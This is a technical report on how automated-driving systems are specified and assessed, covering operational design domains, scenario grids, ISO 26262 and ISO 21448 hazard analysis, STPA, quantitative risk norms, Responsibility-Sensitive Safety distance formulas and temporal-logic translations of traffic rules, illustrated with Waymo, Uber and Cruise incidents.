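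Numbers remove only part of the ambiguity. Because rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, Khastgir requires an ODD to state the period and area over which a rainfall figure applies. A weather station's average may hide a much stronger burst at the car's position. The rainfall rate is also only a proxy for how rain affects the system. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) lists several ways rain impairs sensors, including scattering, signal loss and water sticking to surfaces.

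A specification could instead define the limit by how conditions affect the car, for example by the distance at which it can still detect lane markings. The car can check this directly, but it then relies on the same camera both to drive and to judge whether conditions are good enough to drive. If the camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, the car will also classify the conditions as good enough.

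Even a published operational design domain (ODD) can include vague limits. PAS 1883 reproduces one from an off-road trial in London's Olympic Park. That ODD limits rainfall to 10 mm/h and wind to 15 m/s, but for standing water it allows "small depths only".

Makers can also adjust limits based on operating data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes learning them with decision trees, using automated valet parking as an example. This could correct a badly chosen limit, but only for an attribute that is already recorded.

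### How companies define it

*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people about how their organisations define a system's context, meaning the wider situation in which it will work, and derive an ODD from it. Seven worked for suppliers of sensor systems in Sweden and the United States, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. Each interview lasted about an hour. Four of the interviewees then joined a focus group, which voted on the researchers' list of problems.

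All 13 interviewees accepted SAE's definition of an ODD and said that there was no standard format for one. They were less sure how the ODD related to the context. Two considered them identical, while most regarded the ODD as a representation of the context. The order of work also differed. One interviewee's team began with a use case, explored the context in which it would occur, and derived the ODD from that. Another team began with a provisional ODD, derived use cases from it, and adjusted both until they fitted each other.

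More seriously, interviewees reported that people often did not label assumptions about the context as assumptions, so developers could not tell them from facts. The functions' developers often had little part in defining the context and sometimes misunderstood it. No one had a good way to show that an ODD was complete or to tell whether a running system was still inside its context. Most interviewees also wanted a description of the zone just beyond the ODD, where the system performs less well but is still safe. The eight seconds without lane markings in the example above would fall in that zone.

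The study is small, most of its interviews were at one supplier, and its focus group included only people who had already been interviewed. It is good evidence that these problems occur, but it doesn't show how common they are. ISO 34503 and OpenODD appeared later and have largely resolved the complaint about formats, though a company can use them and still not write down its assumptions or invite its developers to meetings.

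### From a sentence to 3,960 tests

An ODD describes the conditions, and a scenario adds what the road users do. Engineers write scenarios at three main levels. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower vehicle cuts in from the next lane". A *logical* scenario expresses this as parameters, each with a range of values. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value, for example a car doing 90 km/h on a dry road when a vehicle doing 50 km/h moves in 15 metres ahead. ISO also lists an abstract level between functional and logical.

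ISO 34502, the companion standard on using scenarios to evaluate safety, groups scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from perception, traffic or vehicle control. A cut-in is mainly a traffic scenario, but low sun could make it a perception scenario too, and a slippery road would add a vehicle-control problem.

Here is a possible grid for the cut-in, using the motorway ODD above. The ranges are invented.

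| Parameter | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own speed | 60–110 km/h | 10 km/h | 6 |
| How much slower the other vehicle is | 10–60 km/h | 10 km/h | 6 |
| Gap when it is 30 cm into the lane | 5–50 m | 5 m | 10 |
| Its sideways speed | 0.5–2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 4 |
| Rainfall | 0, 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h | – | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 4,320 concrete scenarios. Some make no sense, because if the car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle is 60 km/h slower, the other vehicle is standing still and cannot cut in. Requiring the other vehicle to do at least 20 km/h removes three of the 36 pairs of speeds and leaves 3,960 scenarios. At 20 seconds each, one computer simulating in real time would need 22 hours to run them. Halving every interval in the grid would increase the original total from 4,320 to 80,465.

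The EU's cut-in formula, described earlier, can supply a pass mark. The grid contains 330 combinations of speeds and gap, before sideways speed and rain are included. With braking at 6 m/s², as before, the other vehicle cuts in too late in 53 of them. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², that number rises to 89. The 36 additional combinations, each with four sideways speeds and two levels of rain, give 288 concrete cases that are avoidable under the formula but not with the braking available on the wet road.

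Given this result, the engineers should revisit the ODD. The simplest remedy is to make one limit depend on another. In Khastgir's example, a system is limited to 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain. Khastgir warns that a plain checklist may not capture this kind of dependence.

ASAM's OpenSCENARIO standards let engineers write scenarios in a form that simulators can run. The XML standard is mainly for predictable, highly precise scenarios, so it suits concrete cases. The other standard is a programming language for more abstract scenarios, and ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 of it in March. The engineer states the parameters and constraints, such as the minimum of 20 km/h, and a tool generates the variants. The language has no built-in function for how likely each value is, although engineers can connect an external one. Without one, the grid gives a rare closing speed of 60 km/h much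 the same weight as an everyday 10 km/h. Passing all 3,960 cases would also provide no evidence about anything left out of the grid, such as a row of cones.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo knew that road works would be an issue on freeways. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that when the company began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann noted that construction and police activity can be different there. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to a news report reposted by Freedom Bunker as *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled its fleet in June, and that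 the recall filing described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo updated the software and resumed the rides in July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides elsewhere. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said the November construction-zone events caused no injuries or collisions. It also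 claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers overall, though a good average record doesn't rule out a specific, repeated fault.

It is harder to tell whether the specification was at fault. The public accounts establish that the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, even after the summer's update, but not whether Waymo's ODD included freeway road works. If it did, the cars drove badly inside their ODD, and if it didn't, they failed to detect that they had left it. According to the June filing, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first cause points to perception, while the second suggests that a car might see the cones and enter anyway because of a badly chosen rule.

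Excluding road works from the ODD would not have been enough in either case. Road works are an ordinary part of the freeways where Waymo operates, so the car would still have to recognise them to stay out. For now, the DMV has excluded freeways altogether, a limit that a car can check on a map. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

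The flooding cases are better evidence of a flaw in the specification. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept away, the second such incident in the city that month, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA described the defect as software that may allow a car to "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Since the car slowed, it had probably detected something, but it responded wrongly. Perhaps the rules allowed it to cross shallow water and it could not judge the depth, which is the problem with a limit such as "small depths only". That is a guess, and an outside observer could not distinguish this from a poor estimate of depth by the perception system.

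Waymo first responded by, in effect, narrowing its ODD. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on the day of the incident. Waymo said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. These restrictions used rain and location as proxies for water depth. The proxies may have been inadequate, since Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May over cars entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

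## From hazards to safety goals and numerical risk targets

An ODD and a set of scenarios describe what a car will meet on the road. Engineers also need to know which mistakes would be dangerous and how rare those mistakes have to be. They work this out in a hazard analysis, ideally before they choose sensors or write software. The analysis produces safety goals, which are the top-level requirements on the vehicle. For automated driving, it increasingly also produces a numerical risk target, such as a maximum rate of deaths per hour.

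### Rating a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers first list the ways a function could malfunction. They pair each malfunction with driving situations in which it could hurt someone, then score each pair for severity, exposure (how often drivers are in that situation) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid harm). Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, list the classes, which are roughly as follows:

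| Score | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The scores determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table that amounts to adding up the scores, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total gives "quality management" (QM), meaning the carmaker's ordinary development practice is enough.

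Here is the procedure for automatic emergency braking in a car with a driver. The ratings are illustrative.

| Step | Braking without cause | Failing to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Full braking on a clear road | No braking for a stopped car |
| Situation | Motorway at 120 km/h, vehicle close behind | Fast approach to stopped traffic |
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4, almost every drive | E2, a few times a year |
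| Controllability | C3, the driver behind has too little room | C1, the driver can use the pedal |
| Level | 10, ASIL D | 6, QM |
| Safety goal | Do not brake hard without an obstacle in the car's path | None required |

The C3 in the middle column follows from arithmetic. Suppose the car brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. A driver following less than 50 metres behind will hit the car, and one 20 metres behind will hit it with a speed difference of 43 km/h.

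Emergency braking gets the strictest safety level for braking too much and none for braking too little. This makes some sense, since a driver whose emergency braking fails is no worse off than one whose car never had it. But the difference gives engineers a reason to prefer missed detections to false ones, as Ford did with BlueCruise.

The right-hand column depends on the driver. In a Level 3 car, whose driver may be reading, controllability becomes C3 and the total rises to 8, or ASIL B. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3 and reach the same scores in an example of a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane.

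An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must work. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends injecting faults during software testing, while at lower levels it only recommends this. When a driver is in the car, engineers can often meet the strictest safety goals with a simple measure. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system, where a cap on steering force prevents any swerve too violent for the driver to correct, without needing cameras. A cap on braking works similarly, but it can't be very tight, because the car may have to brake from 80 km/h to a stop for a real obstacle.

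### How far the ratings can be trusted

The ratings are judgements, and experts disagree about them. Khastgir and colleagues divided 12 functional safety practitioners into three groups and had them rate two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The groups' first ratings ranged from ASIL A to ASIL C for the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and from QM to ASIL B for unintended braking. After some participants changed groups, two groups rated the pedestrian case ASIL C and the third rated it QM.

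The researchers then handed out tables of rules for scoring severity and controllability. In the next round, all three groups disagreed on both hazards. In the last round, they agreed on ASIL A for unintended braking, although one group still scored severity differently. The experiment was small, and its 25-minute rounds were much shorter than a real analysis. But most participants had taken part in international discussions on ISO 26262, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

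The way a team divides up situations also affects the exposure score. "Motorway, at dusk, in rain, with a lorry behind" is rarer than "motorway", so it may score lower. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) avoids fine divisions for this reason, and gives each safety goal the highest level found in any situation. Teams can also be tempted to divide situations finely because a lower level makes development cheaper.

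### When nothing has broken

A more basic limit of ISO 26262 is that the part containing the hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems. It assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with potholes. Failing to slow down for one is a malfunction, which engineers will analyse, only if the description of the function includes slowing down for potholes. Likewise, if a maker designs a car to ignore stationary vehicles when travelling above 100 km/h, hitting one at that speed is not a malfunction.

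This is a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448. Engineers again start from dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, but then look for weaknesses in the design and for the *triggering conditions* that expose them. For example, a radar's poor height measurement is a weakness that does no harm on a flat road. A steel bridge beyond the crest of a hill is a triggering condition, because just before the crest the bridge may appear to be an obstacle in the lane. The resulting dangerous behaviour is full braking at 120 km/h.

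The engineers might add a camera check, correct the map or limit the braking force, and then repeat the analysis. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard's search for hazards explicitly extends beyond the ODD. That is sensible, given that Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

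| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A stopped car on a straight, dry road. Engineers keep the test and repeat it after each change. | The bridge behind the crest. Engineers fix the system or restrict its use. |
| **Unknown** | Situations the system would handle, though nobody has checked. | Situations nobody has thought of. Engineers search for them with road trials and fleet data. |

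*A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (Sini and Violante, 2020) describes the aim as at least moving scenarios from "unknown and unsafe" to "known and unsafe", so that engineers can address them. Nobody can count the unknown and unsafe scenarios that remain, so the standard requires engineers to keep monitoring cars after release.

Using two standards for one car creates some duplication. Phantom braking might come from a flipped bit in memory, a software bug or a misclassified object, but the danger to people in the car behind is the same. For Level 3, Werling and colleagues therefore rate the dangerous behaviour once, whatever its cause, and separate the causes only when they design and test the parts. This seems better than running two analyses that might not match.

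### Unsafe control actions

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from decisions. Engineers draw the controllers in a system, including the human ones, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. They then work through the ways each command could be dangerous. For "apply the brakes", the list might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
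|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car ahead has stopped and the system does not brake |
| Given when harmful | The system brakes on a clear motorway with a lorry behind |
| Given at the wrong time | The system brakes for a pedestrian half a second too late |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The system stops the car, then releases the brakes before the driver has found the pedal |

The first two rows repeat the hazards rated earlier, but the last is new. In it, every sensor works, the system recognises the obstacle and the car stops as specified. The designers assumed that the driver would take over at a standstill, but the driver assumes that the car will stay stopped, so a car with an automatic transmission creeps forward into the person it has just avoided. As Ribeiro and Castro explain in *Safety & Security Alignment in Requirements Engineering Process for Autonomous Vehicles*,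 components can cause an accident through their interaction even when none of them fails.

An analyst using ISO 21448 could also find the creeping car, since the standard covers bad specifications and foreseeable misuse. But a search for triggering conditions tends to lead to glare, rain and odd reflections more readily than to the question of who is holding the brake. STPA won't reveal that this radar confuses bridges with cars unless somebody on the team knows about radar. It also doesn't rank unsafe commands, so engineers can't use it to decide which of 200 deserves the most work, and it lacks ISO 26262's detailed rules for faulty hardware. Engineers therefore combine methods. For example, a study of conventional hydraulic brakes for NHTSA used STPA alongside an ISO 26262 hazard analysis and two older techniques for listing failures.

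### Comparing with human drivers

Under ISO 21448, engineers have to separately set an acceptance criterion for how often the car may make a dangerous mistake. They usually start from human driving.

In the standard's own example, which Betschinske and colleagues work through, a system may perform emergency braking without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, the limit would be one false braking every 2 million kilometres.

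That limit is strict in one way, because most false braking hurts nobody. If another vehicle is close behind half the time, and its driver fails to stop in one case out of five, only one false braking in ten causes a crash. The limit then relaxes to one false braking per 200,000 kilometres. Engineers need evidence for both fractions, because it is easy to estimate them too optimistically.

In another way, the criterion is too lenient. Betschinske and colleagues note that emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. If it prevented half of them and caused as many new ones as human drivers had without it, the total would rise by 50%. They suggest an extra factor to correct for this, which seems necessary if the aim is safer roads.

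For automated driving, the usual comparison with human drivers is a *positive risk balance*, meaning that using the system reduces risk on average. Werling and colleagues require this separately for fatal injuries, severe or worse injuries, and injuries of any kind, each with a safety margin, so a system can't pass by preventing many minor injuries while causing a few more deaths. They exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, and a fair comparison requires excluding the same kind of collision from the human figures.

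### A fixed rate per hour

Authorities could instead publish a number. In a footnote to Annex II of its 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left Annex II unchanged, so the figure still stands. At that rate, 10,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would be involved in three or four deaths a year.

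Most countries publish deaths per distance, so comparing them with this figure takes a conversion. American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, according to NHTSA's statistics. That is 7.8 per billion kilometres. At an assumed average speed of 50 km/h:

7.8 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per km × 50 km per hour ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

The European figure is about a quarter of this, partly because European roads are safer and the Commission based its figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

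The American rate per hour would be half as high at 25 km/h and twice as high at 100 km/h, so a limit per hour is easier for slow vehicles to meet. A shuttle that averages 15 km/h and just meets the Commission's figure would have 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres. That is not much better than the American average, although one would expect a vehicle at that speed to be far safer. To meet the same figure, a car averaging 100 km/h could have no more than one death per billion kilometres. National averages also mix motorways with city streets, so a maker should use figures for roads like those in its ODD.

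### Dividing up the risk

A rate for the whole vehicle still has to become a safety goal that engineers can design for. In the example of the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues multiply three estimates: how often the situation occurs, how likely a crash is if the car doesn't react, and how likely such a crash is to kill. The numbers are invented. The situation occurs once every 50 hours, a crash is then certain, and one crash in ten is fatal. Without any reaction from the car, that makes 0.002 deaths per hour. If the engineers allow this situation 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react in

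10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of cases, or one in 2 million.

Sometimes the estimate shows that no safety goal is needed. In another of their examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead so rarely that the team accepts the risk. In a third, the planned sensors can't realistically meet the tolerable failure rate for automatic lane changes, so the team drops the feature. Finding this out later would probably have wasted more development work.

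The calculation also shows that an ASIL is a poor guide to how often a system may fail. The hazard is only ASIL B, yet a limit of one failure in 2 million is so demanding that the designers need three largely independent sensor channels. A Level 3 car needs both an ASIL, which determines the care taken against faults and bugs, and a numerical target, which limits how often the finished system may misjudge the situation. Demonstrating that a car meets such a target is a separate and much harder problem.

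In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) go further and propose replacing the ISO 26262 hazard analysis for automated driving. They argue that nobody can list all the situations such a car will meet, and that exposure is no longer fixed in advance, because a car that keeps its distance will rarely need to brake hard. Weak brakes are dangerous for a human who expects strong ones, but an automated car that detects that its brakes are weak can slow down earlier.

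Their alternative starts with a *quantitative risk norm*, which sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm. Engineers then define types of incident, estimate how often each leads to each class of harm, and give every type a permitted rate. Each rate becomes a safety goal, such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at under 10 km/h, to below this frequency". The table below is a small example covering only collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The 70/30 split of injuries in the first row comes from the paper's example, and the other figures are invented.

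| Per 10 million hours | Permitted incidents | Light injuries | More serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact below 10 km/h | 8 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Impact at 10–70 km/h | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| **Budget** | | 6 | 3 | 0.2 |

The injuries are within budget but the deaths exceed it, so the engineers must cut the permitted rate of faster impacts by a third, from 1 to 0.67. Near misses can also have budgets. Warg and colleagues include passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h, which frightens people without injuring them.

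The main attraction of this classification is that it can be complete. Every conceivable collision involves some object at some speed, so a well-made classification covers them all, which no list of driving situations can guarantee. It doesn't identify every cause, however, so engineers still have to study scenarios to find out why the car might hit someone, as the paper accepts. The paper also argues that automated driving needs no separate analysis of whether the intended function is safe, because "drive safely from A to B" is safe by definition. That argument is incomplete, because whoever writes the detailed requirements must still decide what driving safely means in a situation such as a flooded underpass.

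A budget also makes some uncomfortable choices explicit. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that stating how many people a system may kill per hour will be controversial, and that a low total would not make a system acceptable if all its victims were children. ISO 26262 contains similar trade-offs, but its letter ratings make them harder to see.

### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then about 110 metres away, travelling at roughly 70 km/h, and could have stopped in less than 40 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not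 predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The investigators found that the system had not been designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Drivers commonly see pedestrians cross outside a crosswalk, but Uber's design did not account for it. The hazard did not require any part to fail, so an ISO 26262 analysis could easily have missed it, and ISO 21448 did not yet exist. The EU's 2022 regulation now includes such crossings in its list of example events, with yielding, slowing and stopping as the response.

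Uber had also specified a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In effect, Uber treated a failure to brake as controllable because a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver was watching a video on her phone, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

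On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

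Perception and the specification were both partly to blame. Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped door but terrible with somebody under the car, so the specification should have required the car to stay put unless it could establish that nobody was there. STPA is well suited to finding this problem because an analyst has to consider when pulling over would be harmful. Under a risk norm, both crashes would have counted against the budget for pedestrians, but the norm would not have helped anyone anticipate them.

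The EU regulation, written a year before the Cruise crash, covers behaviour after a collision. The vehicle must aim to stop and to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means coming to a standstill in the safest possible place. It may not resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe state. The clause does not require a check for people under the vehicle before the manoeuvre. The regulation's general duty to give human life the highest priority would still forbid dragging someone, but an engineer working only from the clause on collisions could specify much the same manoeuvre as Cruise did.

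## Writing down what counts as correct driving

Engineers need a specification of behaviour as well as safety goals. A goal such as "do not injure pedestrians" doesn't specify when a car like Cruise's should pull over after a crash and when it should stay where it is. A specification of behaviour covers how close is too close, who goes first and what to do when two rules conflict. Human drivers learn this from traffic law, driving lessons and years of watching other people, and nobody has written much of it down.

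Engineers have four main ways to specify correct driving. They can calculate a minimum distance, translate traffic law into logic, rank rules by importance, or describe a model driver whom the car must match. Distance formulas and model drivers are used in products and regulations. At least one company has used ranked rules in its own cars, while translating traffic law into logic is still a research method.

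### A formula for following distance

The best-known distance rules belong to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, developed for its own automated driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash and that it allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

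It has five rules. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see far, and it must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The first of these leads to a formula for the gap between two cars in one lane:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | – |
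| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b₁ | The least the rear car will brake after that | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| b₂ | The hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car takes half a second to respond and happens to be accelerating. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers in that half second. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car, which the rear car can use as well. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap comes to

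15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres if b₁ is 4 m/s²

15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 ≈ 39 metres if b₁ is 6 m/s².

Both lines use the same traffic and the same rule, but changing one assumption halves the gap. If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly this distance, a motorway lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour in the first case and 2,450 in the second. A 79-metre gap also encourages other drivers to move into it, and the car then has to fall back again.

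The shorter gap is safe only if the assumption holds. Suppose the rear car follows at 39 metres but can brake at only 4 m/s² because its tyres are worn. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 64 km/h, even though it complied with the formula until braking began. A requirement that states only "the car shall keep the RSS distance" therefore specifies little without values for b₁ and b₂.

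By comparison, UN Regulation 157 has a table of distances rather than assumptions, and it requires 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the other values unchanged, RSS requires 30 metres if b₁ is 4 m/s² and 17 metres if b₁ is 6 m/s², so a maker could satisfy RSS at a distance well below the legal minimum.

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the car in front. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores it or stops the car before contact, so the next episode starts safely too. Engineers can work out the response to each nearby car separately and then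 apply the strictest one, which reduces the computation needed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove the same result for travel along the lane.

The proof is sound, but it depends on the front car never braking harder than b₂, and the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Setting b₂ very high would remove the risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every vehicle in front as if it could stop instantly, which in the example means a gap of 135 metres with the gentler braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values, with different values for wet or icy roads.

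### What IEEE 2846 fixes

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, is the closest thing to an official answer. It covers the assumptions that a safety model such as RSS makes about other road users. IEEE (2022) presented the near-final draft in slides. For each of several common scenarios, such as following a vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, the draft lists what the model must make assumptions about. In car following, the model must assume a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake, but the draft gives only a symbol for this limit, not a value.

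The draft standard says the limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. This definition allows a wide range of limits. In a literature review that accompanies the standard, the maximum measured pedestrian speeds were 1.8 m/s for walking and 4 m/s for jogging in one study, and 12.4 m/s (roughly Usain Bolt's top speed) for running in another source.

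The choice between these speeds greatly affects how fast a car can drive. A pedestrian standing three metres to the side of the car's path and moving at 1.8 m/s needs 1.7 seconds to get in front of it. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres. The car in the first example of this report could stop in 20.7 metres, so it can drive past at 50 km/h. At 12.4 m/s, the pedestrian needs only a quarter of a second, and the car would have to crawl past every occupied pavement. Nobody would choose the sprinter's speed, but the standard doesn't rule out either speed or specify a value between them.

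*WG*, the web page of the IEEE working group behind the standard, lists a 2025 amendment and a separate guidance document, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find and validate suitable values. The page also says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

In January 2022 the working group knew of only two assumptions of this kind in regulation. UN Regulation 157 treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets makers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure for b₂ adds 11 metres to both gaps in the RSS example. The IEEE standard leaves such numbers to its users, and the risk depends on them, so IEEE's slides seem too generous in describing it as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. It works better as a checklist, because makers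 who follow it at least have to write down how hard they expect other people to brake, and officials can then ask them why they chose that figure.

### Traffic law as logic

Traffic law covers far more than following distance, but legislators wrote it for people. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated a set of German motorway rules into a form that a computer can check. They argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car records the traffic around it, so it can follow exact rules.

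They work in four steps. They collect the legal texts and the court decisions that interpret them, restate each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it, define the terms it needs, such as "in the same lane", and finally combine these in temporal logic, which is logic with operators for time. One rule in section 4 of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. With slightly simplified names, it becomes:

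```
G ( same_lane(car, other) ∧ ahead(other)
    ∧ ¬ O[0,t] ( cut_in(other) ∧ P ¬cut_in(other) )
    ⇒ safe_distance(car, other) )
```

G means "at every moment", O[0,t] means "at some moment in the last t seconds", and P means "at the moment before". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". The third condition identifies the moment a cut-in began. The formula requires the car to keep a safe distance at all times from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last t seconds. If t is three, the car has three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle starts to cut in.

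Most of this is a faithful translation, but two things in it are not in the text of the rule. One is t, which the researchers had to add because a car can't restore a gap instantly. The other is the meaning of "safe distance". *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), which discusses the same sentence, notes that this depends on speed, reaction time, tyres, weather and road surface, and so can be only partly defined. Defining it presents the same difficulty as choosing b₁.

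Section 4 also forbids drivers to brake hard without good reason, and here the translation starts to struggle. The formula itself is very short: at every moment, no unnecessary braking. All the difficulty lies in the word "unnecessary", which Maierhofer and colleagues replace with three permitted cases:

- There is no vehicle ahead, and the car brakes no harder than a set threshold.
- There is an obstacle ahead, and the difference in acceleration stays within another threshold.
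- The car is already too close to a vehicle ahead in its lane.

All other braking counts as unnecessary. If smoke comes out of the bonnet on an empty road, or a police officer waves the car down, hard braking fits none of the three cases and so breaks the rule. A court would very likely find it justified. The third case is too permissive, because a car that has been tailgating can brake with any force without breaking this rule, though it breaks the distance rule. Engineers could add smoke and police officers to the list, but the list of good reasons for braking has no natural end. This is the main weakness in the argument that exact rules suit machines. Vague words help courts that lack evidence, but they also let courts accept reasons that the legislator never thought of.

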